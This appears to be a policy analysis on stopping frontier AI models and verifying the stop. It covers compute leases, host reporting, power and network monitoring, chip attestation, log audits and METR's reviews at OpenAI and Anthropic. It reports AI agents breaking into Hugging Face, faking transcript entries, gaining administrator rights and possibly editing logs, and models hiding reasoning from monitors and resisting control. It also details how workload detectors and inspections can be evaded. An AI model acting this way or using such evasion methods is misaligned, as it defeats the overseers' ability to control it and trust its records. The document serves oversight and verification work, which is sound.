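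The companies' public statements differed on how long the lease would last. SpaceX's first public filing, quoted in Willison (2026), described monthly payments through May 2029 and said either side could leave on 90 days' notice. On 28 May Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote that the lease was for 180 days, with 90 days' notice after that, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. A Reuters report in The Standard noted that the filing did not mention six months. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* puts the value of a six-month deal at no more than $7.5 billion, against $45 billion for three years.

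The final prospectus of 12 June added that neither side could give notice during the first three months, which explains most of the difference. Three months plus the 90-day notice period is about 180 days, so Musk was probably describing the lease's minimum length and the filing its maximum.

The October terms are longer. At least two agreements now exist, with fixed periods ending in January and March 2027, and either side can give 90 days' notice only after those periods end. Anthropic's filing gives months but not days, so estimates of the earliest exit differ. Cape Fear Advisors puts it at early April for the first agreement and the end of May for the second, while Infobae puts it about a month later for each. As of early December 2026, SpaceX therefore cannot end either agreement by notice for at least four months.

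### Musk's statement about harm to humanity

When SpaceX and Anthropic announced the deal in May, Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported that the formal announcement had no such condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

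SpaceX's filings don't show whether the clause exists, because the company did not file the contract. On 29 May staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, asked whether SpaceX had considered filing it. SpaceX replied that the agreements were ordinary business and that it did not substantially depend on them, since either side could leave on 90 days' notice and other customers would easily take the capacity. The terms SpaceX has disclosed cover the price, the dates and the notice period, but not harm. The contract could still contain the clause, but there is no public evidence that it does.

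Musk may only have meant SpaceX's ordinary right to end the lease by giving notice. SpaceX can use that right for any reason, including a dangerous model, a shortage of chips or a change of mind. In his posts of 28 May, Musk gave a shortage as the reason SpaceX might want the machines back. When an unconfirmed report in November suggested that the lease would end by mid-2027, he replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according to Infobae.

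If SpaceX does have a separate right to reclaim the machines, someone has to decide what counts as harm. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk would, and calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Musk's company sells Grok, which competes with Anthropic's Claude. His opinion of Anthropic has also changed quickly. In February he called its AI "misanthropic and evil" (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*), and in May he said he had met its senior staff and was impressed. The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg that the deal had an 80% chance of lasting two years, and that the wording of the provision mattered less than who was running it.

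SpaceX also has a financial reason to keep its tenant. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion, and Bloomberg has identified that customer as Anthropic. SpaceX is therefore unlikely to withdraw the machines over a minor incident, but it may also hesitate over a serious one. This financial reason is weaker if SpaceX could easily find other customers, as it told the SEC.

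A usable clause would need a trigger that both sides can check. SpaceX's lease to Google has one for late delivery. Cape Fear Advisors explains in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that if SpaceX failed to deliver about 110,000 chips by 30 September, Google could, after a one-month grace period, cancel the lease or take fewer chips for less money. Harm is harder to define than a missed delivery, but a contract could list specific events, such as a model attacking outside systems, and name an independent assessor to confirm them.

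### What would happen if SpaceX took the machines back

SpaceX could cut the network or power to Anthropic's machines within minutes, but ending the lease by notice takes months. In July, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems about three days after reaching the open internet, so a 90-day notice period would be too long to help in a similar emergency. If SpaceX cut off the machines immediately without a contractual right to do so, Anthropic could sue, and a court would decide much later whether the danger had justified the cutoff.

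Cloud companies' standard terms commonly let them suspend a customer whose use threatens other people's security. Contracts for very large clusters are usually negotiated individually, so they may set stricter limits on when a host can act. Infobae reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. For safety, a right to suspend service for a few days would be more useful than a right to end the lease, because it would take effect at once and a mistake would do the tenant much less harm.

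Losing the Colossus sites would not stop Claude. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the capacity goes mainly to inference for Claude's subscribers. Anthropic could send some of their requests to machines at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and limit how much each customer could use. But Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its other facilities might not make up for the loss of a large one, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

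The shortfall would probably be large. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, including $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments. Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, but the $5.0 billion is close to what SpaceX received from its largest customer. If these are the same payments, SpaceX received about half of the $9.86 billion. Its share of the capacity would be lower, because short-term computing costs significantly more than comparable long-term capacity, according to Anthropic.

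Much of the replacement capacity will arrive late. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing, or can still be terminated. The company expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027, which is months after SpaceX could leave. Anthropic also has firmer contracts that will add capacity sooner.

A withdrawal by SpaceX would therefore sharply reduce Anthropic's computing power, but Anthropic would choose what to cut. It might drop free users and older products while keeping the model that had worried SpaceX, particularly if that model earned the most money. A host can reduce its tenant's total computing power, but it needs the developer or a government to stop a particular model.

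### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

In June 2026 a host reportedly went to the government about its tenant's model. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns about Anthropic's most advanced models with senior officials (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, Arab News, 2026). The Miami Herald, citing other outlets, reported that Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information that could help in cyberattacks. The order that made Anthropic withdraw the model followed on 12 June.

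Amazon has not confirmed the details. Its spokesperson told GeekWire that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't disclose those discussions. Several news organisations reported Jassy's role, so it is probably true, but it is less clear that his warning alone caused the order. GeekWire cites an Axios report that at least five companies raised concerns the day before the order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists fears about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported causes.

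Amazon's researchers reportedly found the problem by using the model, as any sufficiently skilled customer could have. There is no sign that Amazon learned anything from the machines it hosts or withdrew any of them. Its position probably helped it reach officials, who are more likely to take a call from the head of a company that supplies much of Anthropic's computing.

Amazon's motives are hard to judge because it has many ties to Anthropic. It has invested roughly $13 billion in the company, which has committed $100 billion to Amazon's cloud. Withdrawing Fable 5 would hurt both, so Jassy had a reason to stay silent. But Amazon also makes competing models. Anthropic told investors that its cloud suppliers could favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

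The episode suggests that a warning from a host can lead to action within about a day. It also shows that a disputed warning can harm customers, who lost Fable 5 for 19 days over help that, according to Anthropic's tests, other public models could also give. A host's report should prompt officials to start their own tests at once, but it shouldn't replace those tests, especially when the host is also a competitor.

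### Asking cloud companies to identify customers and report large jobs

US officials once planned a formal reporting requirement for cloud companies. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies could act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments. A cloud company would check each large customer's identity, record how much computing it used, and help the government verify that it followed the rules. If a customer broke the rules, the cloud company could cut off its access to the machines.

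The proposal relies on information that cloud providers already collect for billing. A provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and it can often distinguish a large training run from inference by how much data the chips exchange. It can do this without reading the customer's data, but it won't learn from this whether the model is dangerous.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 took up the idea, with a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ calculations for a training run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each running at 40% of a peak rate of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, would reach that number in about 29 days. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained powerful models. In September it proposed a second rule, requiring developers and owners of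 large clusters to report directly to the government.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, before either rule was final, and this removed the basis for the reporting duties. Even if the January proposal had taken effect, it would have revealed nothing about the Colossus lease, because Anthropic is an American company. The proposal also concerned training, so a host would not have had to report thousands of running copies of a finished model.

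Reporting by hosts fails when the host and the developer are the same company. SpaceX would have to verify its own identity as a customer and report its own training of Grok. The September proposal avoided this by requiring the developer to report directly, but officials would then have had no second company's records to compare with the developer's account. For a rented cluster, they could at least ask the host how many machines the developer was using.

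### Models that only the company's own staff use

When something goes wrong with a public model, customers usually notice and report strange answers. Outside researchers also test it, and a competitor or cloud company may complain to the government. An internal-only model has none of these outside observers. An access cut also has no effect on it, because no outsider has access. The mildest way to stop the whole model is therefore an inference stop, which interrupts the work of the staff who would have to order it.

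On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The sources described models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some said that controlling the models in tests had been difficult and at times impossible, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted training to stop, and there was a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

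In the replies these outlets quoted, neither company disputed that its models were hard to control. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Because the sources were anonymous, outsiders can't tell how many colleagues agree with them or exactly what happened in the tests. The report is better evidence of a serious disagreement inside both companies than of how dangerous any one model is.

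Anthropic is right that internal use isn't a safeguard in itself. The OpenAI research model behind most of the July break-in had no customers. Keeping a model internal prevents the public from misusing it, but the model's agents may still have access to the company's code, credentials and clusters. A company that withholds a model because it is hard to control could therefore leave it running where it can do the most damage to the company's own safeguards.

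Renting adds little protection here. A research group running 500 copies would occupy only 2% of the 25,000-machine cluster in the earlier example, so the host would probably notice nothing unusual. But the host would have its own records of the machines and their network traffic, which investigators could compare with the developer's. At Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, an internal model can run entirely on the company's own machines, so the developer holds those records too.

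Anthropic may be moving closer to the position of a developer that owns its cluster. IBTimes UK reports that, under a programme called Anthropic Direct, the company leases chips itself and places them in dedicated buildings that other firms operate for it. The building's operator could presumably still cut the power, but an operator that supplies only space and electricity has even less reason to know about the models than a cloud company that runs the servers.

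Employees are therefore the most likely source of a warning about an internal-only model, particularly at an owned site. Representative Greg Casar said in response to the Axios report that the public should hear from these employees directly. To give a warning in an emergency, employees need a government contact who can receive confidential technical information, and protection from dismissal if they use that contact. They also need to know which model is involved and where it is running, and many won't.

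### Whether concentration makes oversight easier

A government has only a few large owners to deal with, and their biggest sites are hard to hide. Officials could agree with each owner on a secure channel for stop orders and test it every few months. They could not do this with thousands of small operators, some of which would lack the staff to respond at night.

A developer that owns its cluster holds the model, the machines and the records that would show whether it had stopped the model, so there may be fewer independent witnesses. It can also delay an investigation by being slow to explain its systems. The government may hesitate to punish a company it relies on. US agencies, for example, buy rocket launches from SpaceX and cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

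Renting doesn't make the developer and the host fully independent of each other, because a few companies have several roles at once. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, competitors and customers, according to Infobae. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI business, told Roytburg that whoever controls the data centre now really controls how people use AI. That fairly describes an owner such as Google, which controls both the data centre and the model, but it overstates SpaceX's power under the Colossus lease, because SpaceX can't choose which models Anthropic runs or stop them at other hosts.

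Whether it helps for a developer to own its cluster depends mostly on whether the developer wants to stop the model. If it does, ownership is an advantage because one company can halt the model everywhere it controls without negotiating. If the developer refuses, or wrongly believes it has finished stopping the model, a separate host is valuable even with limited information, because the host can cut off the machines or contradict the developer's account. Neither arrangement helps against someone who runs a few copies from stolen weights outside the large companies.

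An owner can recreate part of this check by separating its site staff from its AI laboratory. The site team would keep its own records of machines, power and network traffic in a system that laboratory staff and their agents can't edit. It would also have authority to isolate the network in an emergency without the laboratory's approval. Both groups would still answer to the same chief executive, so the separation protects better against an agent with stolen credentials or a team hiding a mistake than against that executive's decision to keep the model running.

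## Checking from outside what a cluster runs and whether a stop has held

To confirm a stop, an auditor has to show that a named model no longer runs anywhere. No single observation can prove this, because a copy could be running somewhere else. The auditor has to rule out one place after another, preferably with evidence that the company didn't produce. Anyone can buy a satellite image, but stronger evidence requires access to the site, then its records, and finally its chips.

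### Satellite images and building permits

Most public estimates of the size of AI sites come from photographs and paperwork. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its analysts recognise a data centre by its cooling equipment, backup generators and substation. They count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat these can remove, and use that to estimate the power of the IT equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they estimated that seven cooling towers could remove 210.5 MW of heat, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Permits can also show the number and size of a site's diesel generators, which companies usually have to report to local authorities because the generators pollute.

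The analysts estimate computing capacity by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. If they don't know which chips a site has, they infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. An error in either the power or the chip type causes an error in the estimated number of H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI finds that 80% of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, estimated at 1,037 MW, that range is about 740 to 1,450 MW. Estimates can also change suddenly. According to *AI data centers updates*, on 28 October 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate for OpenAI's Abilene site by 50%, from 509,000 to 764,000 H100-equivalents, and its power estimate from 421 to 618 MW. The difference is about what two of the site's eight buildings would use, so Epoch AI had probably missed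 two buildings that were already running. Four days later it added 255,000 H100-equivalents for new construction. Someone who compared only the figures from before and after that week would have thought the site had doubled in size within days.

A good power estimate can still lead to a wrong estimate of computing capacity. On 6 November the analysts cut their capacity estimate for a Huawei site at Wuhu, in China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after changing their view of which chips were inside. Their power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW.

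Satellite monitoring is cheap and well developed, and it needs no cooperation from the company. Drones with thermal cameras can help show whether a building is operating. But Epoch AI estimated on 3 December that its database covered only 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 MW are easy to miss, and analysts often can't tell who uses a site or how much of it they use. A developer could therefore move a model to a site that nobody outside the industry has listed.

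Even perfect images of a cluster could not show which model it is running. The chips do the same kinds of arithmetic whichever weights they have loaded, and they turn nearly all their electricity into heat. If an operator replaced every copy of one model with copies of another, images would still show the cooling fans running. Images are most useful for checking that a whole site has shut down and for identifying places for inspectors to visit.

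### What a power meter can detect

A meter on the supply cable is much more accurate than a count of fans, but its total can also miss a few copies that are still running. In the earlier example, 25 copies were left running on 200 of the cluster's 200,000 accelerators. At 2.15 kW per accelerator, the whole cluster uses 430 MW and the remaining copies use 430 kW. A meter accurate to 0.2% could be wrong by 860 kW, twice the power those copies use, even if nothing else at the site changed.

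The pattern of power use over time is more useful for telling training from inference. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate and then exchange results, roughly once a second. They use less power during the exchange, so the site's demand rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a way to follow this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulated five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take only two readings a second. Of eight methods of hiding the training, only drastically varying the amount of work in each step succeeded. The strongest version hid training in up to 73% of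 five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, the hiding method needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

Checking power data for the rhythm of training could be a good way to verify that a company has paused its training. The evidence is still early, because Kimpson and colleagues tested the method on simulated power data and assumed that the main job used 90% of the power going to AI work. Other jobs with a regular cycle also set off the detector. The method is little help in checking an inference stop, because the readings lack the rhythm of training whether the stop succeeds or fails.

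Sensors on individual chips give more detail. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of its current. The paper's detector learned the current patterns of the operator's declared work, in this case inference and idling, and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. Earlier detectors learned from examples of training instead, and the detection rate of one fell to 43% when training was disguised in a way its examples had not included.

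The detector depends on a recording that contains only the declared work. An operator who trains a model while the inspectors make that recording can make the detector accept training. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, or 90 seconds in about half an hour, reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. The detector then raised no alarms on normal work either, so the inspectors would have had no sign of the failure. Kimpson suggests testing a detector by running some known training, which exposes several faults but would have missed this one.

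The test used one chip and a tiny model with 168 million parameters. During 8.8 hours of declared work, the detector raised one false alarm. At that rate, the 440,000 chips at Colossus 2 in mid-2026 would produce about 50,000 false alarms an hour, so a large site would need a second check before anyone investigated.

It is less clear whether such sensors could recognise a particular model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests recording a signature for each approved job, such as inference on a named model with a given number of chips. A model's signature might differ between 16 chips and 128. A derivative made by further training usually has the same structure as the original and does almost the same arithmetic, so their signatures would be hard to tell apart. An auditor could use signatures to choose which machines to inspect, but would need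 other evidence to show which weights they were running.

### Network traffic

Network records show which machines communicate with each other and how much data they send, but encryption usually hides the content. A few copies still running after a stop would also produce very little traffic. At the 32 kbit/s per copy estimated earlier, 25 copies would send 800 kbit/s out of the site, or 0.1% of what all 25,000 would send.

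Restarting a copy is easier to see because the machine has to load the weights, which moves about 1 TB from storage to its memory in the earlier example. An auditor who monitors traffic from the storage system could ask for an explanation of every transfer of roughly that size. Some of these transfers would be other large models loading. The auditor would miss a restart on a machine that already had the weights on its own drive, so the check is most useful after staff have cleared the local drives.

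*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more thorough method, in which the verifier would record timestamped hashes of all traffic entering or leaving the data centre. If the verifier later questioned a period, the operator would have to show that its declared jobs accounted for the recorded traffic, for instance by running them again. Unexplained traffic would be evidence of an undeclared job. The method could preserve commercial secrets, because the verifier keeps hashes instead of the traffic. But it can't show whether a declared job was allowed, and the operator would have to keep enough data to reproduce its work. As of late 2026 the method is still a research proposal, while ordinary traffic logs are already widely used.

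### Scheduler and billing records

The control plane's logs are the first records that an outside checker could use to identify a model. They list which jobs ran, on which machines, for how long and at whose request. But the developer writes them, and an agent or employee with administrator rights may be able to change them.

An auditor can check the logs by adding up the time they record. A cluster of 200,000 accelerators has 4.8 million accelerator-hours a day, and each hour should appear in the records as a job, idle time or maintenance. If the records account for 99.5% of them, the missing 24,000 hours equal 1,000 accelerators running all day, enough for 125 copies of a model at eight accelerators each. The total therefore has to match very closely to be useful evidence about a handful of copies, and falsely labeling a job would not change the total.

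Billing records are useful for checking a developer's claims because another company often holds them. A host can confirm how many machines a developer rented, and a cloud partner can confirm when customers last paid to use a model. If the developer says it returned 10,000 machines but the host kept billing for them, the discrepancy needs explaining. Neither record shows which weights were running, and internal use may produce no bill. Companies already keep these logs and invoices for their own purposes, so the main obstacle is that outsiders rarely have a right to see them.

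### Inspecting machines on site

Inspectors on site can count the chips, check the machines against the logs and examine what is in memory. They could copy part of the memory and compare it with the suspect model's weights. This should work even if someone has saved the weights at lower precision, which changes the hash, because most of the numbers would still be close to the originals.

Inspectors probably couldn't examine every machine at once, so they would have to take a random sample. Suppose 25 of a cluster's 25,000 machines still run the model. If inspectors check 1,000 machines, they have about a 64% chance of finding at least one copy. To raise that to 95%, they would need to check about 2,800. If only one copy remains, they would have to check 95% of the cluster for the same chance. The calculation assumes that nobody moves a copy to a machine the inspectors have already checked,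 so they should freeze new jobs until they have finished.

A software scan could cover all 25,000 machines in minutes, but it relies on the machines' reports being accurate. It would make sense for inspectors to scan everything, then open a few hundred machines at random to check the scan.

Employees can sometimes reveal what a search misses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom could report a violation or a false declaration. Interviews are less reliable for finding something small, such as a forgotten checkpoint, because only a few people might know about it and none of them may realise that it matters. The paper also notes that AI chips can do other work, such as scientific simulation. Inspectors need a way to identify such jobs, or an operator could describe a hidden model as a simulation.

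On-site inspection uses ordinary computer forensics, but no government or auditor is known to have inspected a whole gigawatt-scale site to confirm that a model had stopped. The US kill switch bill would require the government to verify compliance after an order and would allow inspection as one method.

### Chips that report what they run

Some chips can already measure their firmware and settings and sign the result when a verifier requests it, a process called attestation. Each chip signs with a secret key stored in it by the maker, and the verifier checks the signature against the maker's records. If the firmware has changed, the measurement changes too.

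Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can produce a signed statement of their firmware and security settings, but it doesn't identify the model they are running. To cover the model, trusted software would also have to measure the weights as it loaded them and add their hash to the statement. An auditor could then ask every chip in a cluster for a statement and look for the hash of the stopped model. Even a slightly altered copy would have a different hash, so the auditor would need a list of permitted hashes and an explanation for any others.

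Kimpson and colleagues object that methods built into chips require a verifier to trust hardware that the operator controls. The operator physically holds the chips for years and could try to extract their keys. The verifier also receives no report from a chip that is switched off or missing from the inventory. Anthropic's prototype for checking which weights produced an output shows that a developer can do part of this verification on working systems. There is no comparable public evidence that an outsider has done it across a large cluster.

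### METR's six days at OpenAI

An investigation led by METR came closest to an outside check on the events of July 2026, and its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days in total at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models for the analysis.

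OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions for the review, mostly about how the agents had behaved and why. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning) dated from 7 July or later. The review did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's response, so it did not examine whether OpenAI had stopped the model.

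The reviewers received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They also couldn't run the research model behind most of the activity, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. That is consistent with a successful stop, but the reviewers had only OpenAI's word for it. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR had said in July that investigators of such incidents should be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour.

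OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the review. It limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. It also removed details of how the research model was trained and used, and some figures on transcript length. METR said OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond the redactions METR had marked.

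The records may not be complete or entirely genuine. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, all of them small and easy to spot. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on the cluster that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board a day later. METR thought it unlikely that agents had substantially altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out. So if a model's agents have had administrator rights, an auditor should not accept logs that those agents could have edited as the only proof that they are gone after a stop.

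One of the reviewers' methods would work well for checking whether a stop has held. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor could similarly pick 100 machines at random, note which jobs they were running, and look for those jobs in the scheduler's log. A missing job would show that the log was incomplete, although finding all of them would not prove that the log had no gaps.

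The review also improved because OpenAI let the team return. At first the reviewers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out the limits of that selection and later received a much broader set. METR stood by its findings, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting reviewers in future had affected some decisions during drafting and redaction. An auditor with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about losing access.

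### The dispute over OpenAI's logs

In a letter of 10 August from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), 29 House members asked OpenAI to release the logs publicly and answer 23 groups of questions by 24 August. Among other things, they asked what an auditor would ask first: when the company had fully stopped the agents, and whether it was using the same versions of the models internally for other purposes.

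OpenAI replied on 31 August. According to Casar, it referred the members to its own publications and conference talk, the review by METR and Redwood, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. OpenAI did not release the logs. Casar wrote back on 2 September that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release. He also complained that OpenAI had not explained how it knew it had identified every unauthorised action, and set a new deadline of 15 September.

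OpenAI's report contained less technical evidence than Hugging Face's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report included neither code nor the agents' instructions. A week after Casar's second letter, Senator Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had denied the reviewers any information and whether they had received unrestricted access to the orchestration logs, which record how the company started and managed the agents. He also cited outside researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website. The data METR reviewed did not include those posts, so an investigation based only on company records could have missed them.

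The members have a good case for wanting more than OpenAI's summary, but publishing the full logs would be risky. They may contain stolen credentials, details of unrepaired flaws and workable attack methods. A government agency could examine the full logs in confidence and publish what it had checked. OpenAI could also publish a hash of the logs now, which would reveal nothing about their contents but would let investigators detect any later changes.

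### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more time at Anthropic, for a different purpose: measuring how far AI had sped up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the dates as 12 August to 29 October. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It saw data on training, computing and the results of unreleased models. METR again took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

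METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted from the public version "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions. METR had the right to disclose this, and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but still considered them right.

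This access still produced a result that the public documents could not. Anthropic shared a private version of its August risk report with METR. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can see that METR disagreed with the company about the threshold, but they can't repeat most of the analysis.

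Redactions of this kind matter less for confirming a stop. Inspectors can tell the public that they found a model on no machine without disclosing how its developer trained it. A useful statement could give the number of machines checked, the method and the date without revealing commercial secrets.

*An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says that Anthropic has since begun a longer arrangement, giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. A permanent team could watch a stop as it happened instead of reconstructing it weeks later. Its members would still be there at Anthropic's invitation, and the announcement does not say that they will inspect clusters or verify stops.

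### What companies have to report

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which gives it some information about models that customers never see.

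The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can count only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Whether the July break-in qualified is debatable. Casar says OpenAI's reply to Congress named no agency it had informed. The company may still have made a report, and California keeps these reports confidential.

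New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Like California's law, it applies to developers and does not require a host to report what runs on its machines.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report could reasonably include evidence that any stop had held, but the code doesn't set a standard of proof.

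The US order of October 2023, since revoked, required cluster owners themselves to report the location and total computing power of any cluster in one data centre that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had network links faster than 100 Gbit/s. The computing threshold is about 50,500 H100-equivalents if measured in 8-bit operations, as Epoch AI does. Colossus 2 would be about 29 times the threshold. If the order had survived, the government would have had an official list of large clusters to compare with Epoch AI's, but not a list of the models running on them.

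### A checklist for confirming a stop

The table applies the auditor's checks to OpenAI's stop in July 2026. Its third column lists only public information, and OpenAI may have better evidence that it hasn't released.

| What the auditor confirms | Evidence required | OpenAI's stop in July 2026 | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of weights is complete | A search of all storage, compared with the model record and training logs | OpenAI found another checkpoint four days after it stopped the model and its derivatives | Renamed or altered copies |
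| No outside user can reach the model | Test requests through every API and partner platform | The model had no customers | Access under another product name |
| Every recorded copy has ended | Scheduler logs, matched with readings from the machines | OpenAI received reports on 23 July that all work had ended, but stopped more on 25 July | Logs that agents could edit |
| No other machine has the weights loaded | A scan of every machine, tested by a random physical inspection | METR's review did not cover this | A few copies outside the sample |
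| Nobody can start a new copy | A failed attempt to load the weights while the auditor watches | OpenAI says it encrypted the model and restricted access; METR could not run it | People or services that still hold a key |
| Hosts and partners agree | Their own machine, billing and traffic records | METR's review did not include such records | Whole machines whose contents the host can't see |
| The weights have not left | Outbound traffic records for the whole period, including the time before the alarm | The extent of the breach was outside METR's review | Slow theft, or transfer on a physical drive |
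| The agents have left nothing active | A list of accounts, keys and scheduled jobs, with confirmation from outside owners | OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts; Casar still wanted to know what had become of the stolen credentials | Websites and accounts that nobody has found |
| The stop has held | The same checks after a week and again after a month | The late checkpoint shows why a second search is necessary | Copies restarted between checks |

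If time is short, the auditor should start by trying to load the weights and scanning every machine. The loading attempt tests whether the model can be restarted, and the scan can find copies missing from the company's records. Test requests are quicker, but they would have found nothing in July because the model had no customers.

The auditor's statement should give the places, dates and methods of the search, and the smallest number of copies it would probably have found. For example, if inspectors checked 2,800 machines chosen at random from 25,000 and found nothing, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 25 machines at that site were still running the model, but not that none were. They would also have to list separately any site or partner that had refused to let them in.
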